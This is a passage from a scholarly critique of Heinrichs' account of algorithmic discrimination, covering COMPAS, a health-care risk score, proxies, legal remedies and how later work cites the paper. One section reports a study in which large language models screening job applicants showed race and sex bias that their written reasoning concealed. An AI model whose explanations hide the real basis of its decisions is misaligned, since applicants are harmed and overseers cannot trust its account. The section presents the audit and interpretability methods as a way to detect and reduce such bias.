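Courts in several US states use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), does not fully disclose how it calculates the scores. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28%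 of Black defendants had received a lower-risk label, compared with 47.7% of white defendants.

Northpointe's researchers replied that ProPublica had made statistical errors and used the wrong test. In their view, defendants with the same risk label should be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. COMPAS came close to this standard in ProPublica's data, where 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended.

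Both sets of figures can be right. Binns notes that some measures of fairness are mathematically impossible to satisfy together, except in rare circumstances. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20, who are 40% of the group's 50 non-reoffenders. In the second, it correctly flags 12 and wrongly flags 8, who are 10% of the group's 80 non-reoffenders. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but non-reoffenders in the first are four times as likely to be flagged.

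Heinrichs says nobody can assess the accusation against COMPAS while its formula remains secret. But ProPublica measured the tool's errors without seeing the formula, and much of the dispute was about which errors matter more, which publishing the formula would not settle. Heinrichs partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the debate is mainly about whether the tool's overall effect on particular groups is acceptable.

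Disclosure would help more to explain why the scores differ. Heinrichs' definition of discrimination requires that race explain a defendant's treatment. The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, so checking this means seeing how the other answers affect the score.

#### Proxies

Suppose an employer is not allowed to select by sex. 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women have trait X. If the employer selects everyone with X and no one else, it selects 80 men and 20 women, whether or not its data include their sex.

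Heinrichs points out that people have long used proxies for traits such as sex to get round anti-discrimination rules. Large datasets make a suitable proxy easier to find, and an opaque model makes it harder for others to notice. A program may also pick out a proxy that nobody was looking for. If past managers preferred men, a program trained on their decisions may use a proxy for sex because it helps to predict whom they hired.

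Whether the selection is discriminatory still depends on what X is. The settled weighting probably allows the employer to insist on a licence that the job requires, but not on membership of a rugby club. The AMS model's variable for the regional labour market is a less obvious case. Allhutter and colleagues warn that it could stand in for the disadvantages of ethnic minorities who live in a particular district.

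#### Skewed data

The third route is through the data a program learns from. Heinrichs' main example is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers compared the software's risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

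The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. So the software gave them lower scores even though it predicted costs accurately. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

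Heinrichs presents this as a problem with training data, though he allows that one could also call cost an inappropriate proxy. Neither description is quite right, since the cost records may have been accurate. The developers went wrong in choosing what to predict. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) follows Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst in treating that choice as a separate source of discrimination. For example, a firm that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late disadvantages people who can't afford to live near the office, however well they work.

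Zuiderveen Borgesius also gives a clearer example of skewed training data. In the 1980s a British medical school used its earlier admissions decisions to build a program that sorted applications. The people who made those decisions had apparently been biased against women and applicants with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

### Hiding discrimination or increasing it

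Heinrichs' cases show that opacity can hide discrimination, but it doesn't automatically follow that opacity intensifies it, as he concludes. In Obermeyer's study, secrecy made the problem harder to discover, but the choice of cost as the target caused it. The software would have passed over the same patients if the hospital had told them it ranked them by expected cost.

Concealment could still increase discrimination over time, because an unfair practice lasts longer when nobody notices it, and an employer who doesn't expect to be caught has less reason to stop. Heinrichs' argument needs a claim like this, and he comes close to making it when he says that hidden proxies can undermine the enforcement of established agreements. The claim is plausible, but it is about how organisations behave, and he gives no evidence of how often this happens. He would also have to show that software is harder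 to inspect than the managers and officials it replaces, who often keep their reasons to themselves or don't know them.

The AMS case counts against Heinrichs here. Critics could object to the weight of −0.14 because Synthesis had published it, whereas an adviser who privately marks women down leaves no such number. But the system was far from fully open. Allhutter and colleagues count 96 models, and Synthesis gave accuracy figures for only a few groups. So the case supports Heinrichs' view that people need to see how a system works before they can argue about it properly, but it also suggests that automation sometimes lets them see more of how decisions are made than they could before.

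### Who discriminates when software decides

On Heinrichs' definition, X discriminates against Y. When a program rejects a job applicant, it isn't obvious who X is.

This matters most for accounts on which discrimination requires a state of mind. Binns discusses several philosophers, among them Richard Arneson and Thomas Scanlon, who think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's hostility or lack of respect. Software presumably has no such attitudes, so on these accounts it can't discriminate, although its decisions may be wrong for other reasons. Binns describes two ways the wrong could still be traced to people. The developers may have deliberately built in a bias or negligently ignored one. And if the program learned from past human judgements, its decisions may reflect the fault of the people who made those judgements.

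Heinrichs' definition doesn't strictly require a mental state, because it mentions what X believes only as an alternative to what is the case. He could most naturally say that X is the organisation that uses the software, and he says he is mainly concerned with discrimination by organisations. AMS would then be responsible for how it sorts job seekers, even if no adviser dislikes women. This also fits his view that a discriminator must have some moral reason to weigh, because AMS has one (it wants to spend public money well) and a regression formula does not.

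But then his condition that group membership must "suitably" explain the treatment creates a problem. The hospital in Obermeyer's study applied one rule to everyone and attached no importance to race. Lippert-Rasmussen's doctors likewise attached no importance to sex when they saved the patient with the shorter life. If the doctors don't discriminate, it is hard to see why the hospital does.

Heinrichs could read "suitably" more broadly, so that the condition is met if racial inequality explains the lower costs and the lower costs explain the treatment. The hospital would then meet the condition, but so would almost anyone who applies a neutral rule in an unequal society, so even more would depend on the fourth condition. The difference between direct and indirect discrimination, which he sets aside when defining discrimination, therefore matters a great deal for his best example of algorithmic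 discrimination.

### Old discrimination and new groups

Most of the cases so far involve algorithms reproducing existing discrimination. The medical school's program copied the decisions of its admissions staff, and the AMS weights reflected how employers already treated women and disabled people. Automation can amplify such patterns because an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, whereas prejudiced officials differ from one another. AMS could also have added to the existing discrimination if the feedback loop its critics feared had developed.

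Some algorithmic sorting is harder to trace to old prejudices. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, describes two kinds of "algorithmic group". Some are groups that people can understand but the law doesn't protect, such as dog owners, video gamers or sad teenagers. Others have no human meaning, because a program defines them by mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture. Wachter finds that these groups typically fail the tests lawyers use to decide who deserves protection, including social salience and a history of oppression.

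A definition like Lippert-Rasmussen's excludes most groups that algorithms pick out, because they aren't socially salient. If a bank refuses loans to people who move a mouse in a certain way, it doesn't discriminate on this definition. Heinrichs doesn't require salience, so these people can be a group in his sense, which is an advantage he doesn't mention. But he also requires that the bank violate an established weighting, and hardly anyone has considered what banks may infer from mouse movements. By his own test, it would be premature to call the refusal discrimination.

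Heinrichs might be able to avoid this result in hiring. He thinks people have already agreed that employers should consider only job-related qualifications. That agreement seems to cover irrelevant traits nobody has thought of yet, so an employer who rejects applicants for their mouse movements would discriminate, just as it would by rejecting them for their green eyes. The employer will reply that the movements predict good work and so are job-related. But people haven't settled whether a correlation alone makes a trait relevant.

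Wachter argues that the law should protect algorithmic groups anyway, because their members can lose the same things as other victims of discrimination, such as access to jobs and loans. She calls the harm "artificial immutability". A student who wants to go to university knows to work for good grades, but someone whom a bank rejects for an unknown pattern in their web traffic can't work toward a loan in the same way, so they have as little control over the trait as over one they were born with. Heinrichs could accept this as a reason to adopt a new weighting, while denying that the bank has violated an existing one.

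Heinrichs's own argument about opacity suggests that people may be slow to settle on such a weighting. He says that people need to know what a system takes into account in order to agree on what should count as discrimination. They need this at least as much when they haven't yet settled on a weighting, but he discusses the harm of opacity only for cases where they have. If a bank groups people by their mouse movements without their knowledge, they are unlikely to start a debate about it.

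## The proposed remedies and how later work has cited the paper

Heinrichs' remedies follow from his definition. He wants people to debate openly which traits organisations must not use in a given setting. They then need enough information about each system to check whether it follows what they agreed.

### Agreeing on which traits to forbid

Heinrichs expects these agreements to differ between settings because he thinks no single weighting is right everywhere. An agreement that employers may not select by sex would at least give developers something definite to test for.

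But a list of forbidden traits doesn't settle what to do about traits that correlate with them. Much of the information in a large dataset will correlate with sex to some degree, so banning every correlated trait would leave an employer little to select by. When and why such a trait counts as a proxy is a conceptual problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. The public debate Heinrichs proposes would have to settle this too, for far more traits than people can discuss one by one.

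Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, doubt that anyone can remove race and gender from a hiring system. They studied the promotional material of companies that sell such systems, mainly HireVue, Retorio and myInterview. The companies say their software makes hiring fairer by ignoring race and gender. Drage and Mackereth reply that race and gender are systems of power, not separable attributes of a person, and that the software helps to produce the "ideal candidate" the companies say it finds. For example, if an employer's idea of a confident applicant comes from years of promoting men, deleting the field marked "sex" won't change that idea.

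This is a good objection to relying on a ban on inputs, but Heinrichs can answer part of it. He wants to know which features a system uses, implicitly as well as explicitly, and his weighting can take past unfairness into account. He has less to say about an employer whose habits would be unfair with or without the software.

The debate could also reach a bad result. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, surveyed 1,602 people in Germany about the allocation of COVID-19 vaccines. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and whether teachers or prisoners got priority. People found a decision less legitimate when it favoured a group they didn't prefer, and this effect was no different whether a human or an algorithm decided. Prisoners can't easily keep their distance from one another, so there may be a good medical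 case for vaccinating them early even if most people would rather start with teachers. If the debate only reflects what most people prefer, it could produce a weighting that is unfair to prisoners. Heinrichs' first remedy therefore has the same problem as his definition, which is that people can accept an unjustified weighting.

### Publishing how a system works

Following Barocas and Selbst, Heinrichs says people need to know a system's target variable, class labels, training data and features. The target variable is what the program predicts, such as whether someone will be a good employee, and the class labels are the categories it sorts people into. If a system is simple and only contingently opaque, publishing these details may be enough.

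Disclosing an algorithm's scoring rule can be enough to expose a mistake, as a vaccination programme in Bavaria shows. In early 2021, according to Lünich and Kieslich, an algorithm there offered earlier appointments to people with higher scores. People aged 80 or over scored their age, while younger people in the priority group, such as medical staff, got a random number between 80 and 100. An 80-year-old therefore ranked behind about 95% of the younger people. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and staff had to contact the people the algorithm had passed over. Anyone who read the rule with some care could have found the mistake without knowing anything about machine learning.

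Knowing the features may also help show what kind of discrimination has occurred. In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Thomsen compares four hiring programs. Two belong to employers who want to avoid hiring women, and two to employers with no such aim. In each pair, one program uses the applicant's sex, and the other uses only traits that predict performance because they correlate with sex. Thomsen thinks all four programs discriminate in some way, but that the employer's intention doesn't determine whether the discrimination is direct. He assumes that a program discriminates directly if sex itself affects its output, but not if it uses only correlated traits.

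Heinrichs still takes the employer's intention into account. An employer who chooses criteria in order to keep women out discriminates directly, even if the program that applies them discriminates only indirectly. Heinrichs' list covers which features the program uses, but to judge the employer's choice too, people would need to know why the employer chose them.

EU law now gives individuals some of this information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of a credit score. The court held that the customer must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex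 formula is not enough. A company that claims the details are a trade secret must show them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit, played in a decision.

These rules deal with secrecy better than with discrimination. The Austrian customer can learn why the score was low, but can't tell from that whether women or ethnic minorities generally get lower scores than they should. Finding that out requires comparing many people's scores.

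### When nobody can follow the model

Publishing the details of an essentially opaque system, such as a large neural network, may not help much. Heinrichs calls research on explainable AI especially important for such systems. But he also thinks that traceability (keeping a record of the data and steps that led to a decision), audits and openness about what a system can do are "perhaps the best that can be done" for complex algorithms.

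Later research suggests that audits deserve more of the emphasis. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had large language models decide which job applicants to interview, and compared the decisions by race and sex. Telling the models not to discriminate, which earlier studies had suggested would remove the bias, stopped working once Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer an applicant's group from subtle cues such as college affiliations, and their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

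Someone who read only the models' explanations would have missed the problem. Karvonen and Marks found it by changing the applications and comparing the answers, which doesn't require understanding how a model works. They then identified patterns in the models' internal activity that correlated with race and gender, and neutralised them. This typically reduced the differences to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%. So people can detect and reduce a bias in an essentially opaque system even if they can't follow the whole computation, which makes essential opacity less of an obstacle than Heinrichs suggests.

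The measurements don't show whether the models discriminated in Heinrichs' sense. That depends on whether people have agreed that employers should ignore race even when considering it would help a disadvantaged group, and people disagree widely about this.

Explanations can also mislead people meant to check a system. Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed participants a program's guesses about people's occupations, based on short biographies. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced each guess, but they did not help participants tell correct guesses from incorrect ones. When the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and obviously gendered, participants tended to override guesses that fitted a gender stereotype. When the words looked relevant, participants relied on the program in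 ways that reinforced its stereotyped errors. This weakens the hope that explanations will expose proxies, since the most troublesome proxies often look relevant.

Journalists have run simple tests similar to Karvonen and Marks's. Drage and Mackereth report that the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found that Retorio's video software could attribute a different personality to an applicant who changed clothes. But a tester needs access to the system and has to think of the right thing to change. Nobody will test whether mouse movements affect a loan decision unless they suspect that the bank records them. Disclosing the features a model uses would therefore still be useful, even if nobody could explain exactly how the model combines them.

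### Collecting more personal data

Heinrichs admits that fighting discrimination by collecting more data about people sounds paradoxical, but he thinks the paradox is superficial. He is right about audits, because a lender that doesn't know its customers' ethnicity and can't estimate it can't compare how it treats different ethnic groups. The researchers who examined COMPAS and those who examined the hospital software all needed to know people's race.

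The GDPR restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. As an exception, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. It also proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, many of which were due to apply from August 2026. Sex and age are not among these restricted categories, so a developer can check for bias against women or older people without relying on the exception.

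It is harder to say whether a program should use sensitive data in its predictions. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, criticises what he calls the still dominant paradigm of "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a program treats people fairly if it ignores traits such as race or sex. He proposes separating the question of whether a procedure is fair from whether it distributes benefits justly.

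Unawareness can lead to unfair results. Suppose that 40 of 100 men with a certain criminal record will reoffend, but only 20 of 100 women with the same record. A program that ignores sex and learns from both groups will estimate everyone's risk at 30%. If a parole board releases only people whose estimated risk is below 25%, it will keep all the women in prison, although it would have released them if the program had considered their sex. But if the program considers sex, it treats men and women with identical records differently, which many people will also find unfair.

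Segev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Discrimination, Fairness, and Other Moral Concerns*, argues that using race or sex in this way is neither objectionable nor commendable in itself, because these traits have no moral significance of their own. Any reason for or against using them comes from their connection with things that do matter, and other reasons can outweigh it. In the parole case, a good reason to consider sex is that women would otherwise stay in prison because of a risk they don't pose.

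Heinrichs could agree that the answer depends on such reasons. But in discussing the need for more data, he mentions only the case where people forbid a trait and then need to know whether a program uses it. People might instead decide that a program ought to use the trait. An agreement would therefore have to say what an organisation may do with a trait, not just whether the trait is allowed.

### Algorithms as evidence of discrimination

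In his abstract, Heinrichs says that "as a consequence" algorithms may help to detect hidden forms of discrimination, but he hardly argues for this in the paper. He mentions it in one sentence of the introduction and in two sentences about proxies, where he reports the view of Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), and he leaves it out of the conclusion. It also doesn't follow from his argument about opacity, which if anything suggests the opposite.

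Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that human decisions are often opaque too. A manager may conceal a prejudice or be unaware of it, and a court has to guess at the manager's reasons from a limited number of decisions. An organisation that builds an algorithm has to specify what the algorithm should predict and which data it should learn from. Others can examine these choices if the organisation keeps records of them, and can also run the program again with different inputs. For example, an investigator could submit the same application a thousand times under different names, which would not work with a manager, who would soon notice the repetition.

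Kleinberg and colleagues think this depends on rules that require organisations to keep the relevant records and let investigators see them. So their optimism and Heinrichs' worry are compatible. Both depend on how much access outsiders have to a system, which lawmakers can largely change.

Their comparison with human decision-makers also raises the question of what a system has to be compared with. Thomsen imagines a court that can predict reoffending either with judges, many of them racially biased, or with a program that discriminates less than they do. Discrimination gives the court no reason to avoid the program, even if it is imperfect. But if a second program is also available, and it discriminates more than the first but less than the judges, the court has a reason not to use the second. Thomsen concludes that using a system is morally bad, as far as discrimination is concerned, if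 the system is more badly discriminatory than an available alternative.

Heinrichs says that opacity intensifies discrimination but doesn't specify what alternative he is comparing it with. Thomsen suggests that comparing systems nobody can interpret with an alternative could help people judge them. On that approach, replacing a secretive manager with an equally opaque program needn't make things worse, but the program would be harder to defend if a simple, published formula worked just as well.

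### How other authors have cited the paper

As of 17 November 2025, PhilArchive listed seven works that cite Heinrichs' paper. This is a minimum, since the list won't include every journal or book. Several of these works cite the paper as a general reference on algorithmic bias, and some attribute views to Heinrichs that he doesn't hold.

Lünich and Kieslich quote Heinrichs' phrase "established weighting of relevant ethical concerns" and say that automated systems often violate such weightings. Heinrichs does think that a discriminatory system goes against an established weighting, but he doesn't say how often this happens, and much of his paper argues against general claims of this sort.

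In *AI ageism*, Stypinska (2022) argues that researchers who study bias in AI have concentrated on race and gender and neglected older people. She cites Heinrichs for the idea that people should examine algorithms for their effects on "salient social groups". Heinrichs would presumably agree that such effects matter, but he rejects salience as a criterion for discrimination. His actual view would have supported her argument better, because researchers have less excuse to overlook older people if the definition of discrimination doesn't single out certain groups.

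Drage and Mackereth list the paper among feminist approaches that examine how AI reproduces gendered and racialised biases. Heinrichs discusses discrimination against women, but he doesn't draw on feminist theory, and his account of race and sex as traits that people may forbid is close to what Drage and Mackereth criticise. A review of research on AI and work, also on PhilArchive's list, cites the paper and five other works for the more cautious claim that algorithmic management might reproduce discrimination. None of these four passages contains any discussion of his definition or objection to it.

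Some of the other works on the list address questions closer to Heinrichs's. Gary Chan, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, defends an "equal opportunity merit principle" for hiring with AI and argues that explainable AI can reduce the problem of opacity. Heinrichs similarly says that an applicant's right to be considered solely on job-related qualifications outweighs an employer's right to hire whomever it likes, so Chan's principle could be part of an established weighting of these rights in employment. Kristin Wulff and Hanne Finnestrand also write about explainability, but they focus mainly on why organisations struggle to get enough value from machine learning.

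Segev is closer to Heinrichs philosophically. Neither thinks a decision is wrong just because it relied on race or sex. Segev concludes that the moral status of such decisions is contingent, whereas Heinrichs says that discrimination is always wrong. They disagree less than this suggests, because if relying on sex were justified in the parole case, Heinrichs could agree that the board should do it and deny that it was discrimination.

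Thomsen doesn't cite Heinrichs in *Three lessons*, although Heinrichs draws on Thomsen's earlier criticism of restricting the concept of discrimination to certain groups. For convenience, Thomsen uses a definition that covers any group, but he accepts that people can reasonably disagree about whether to restrict it. His definition is also non-moralized, so he can ask whether a court should use a discriminatory program because every alternative is worse. This question makes little sense under Heinrichs' definition, because people can call the program discriminatory only after weighing the reasons for using it.
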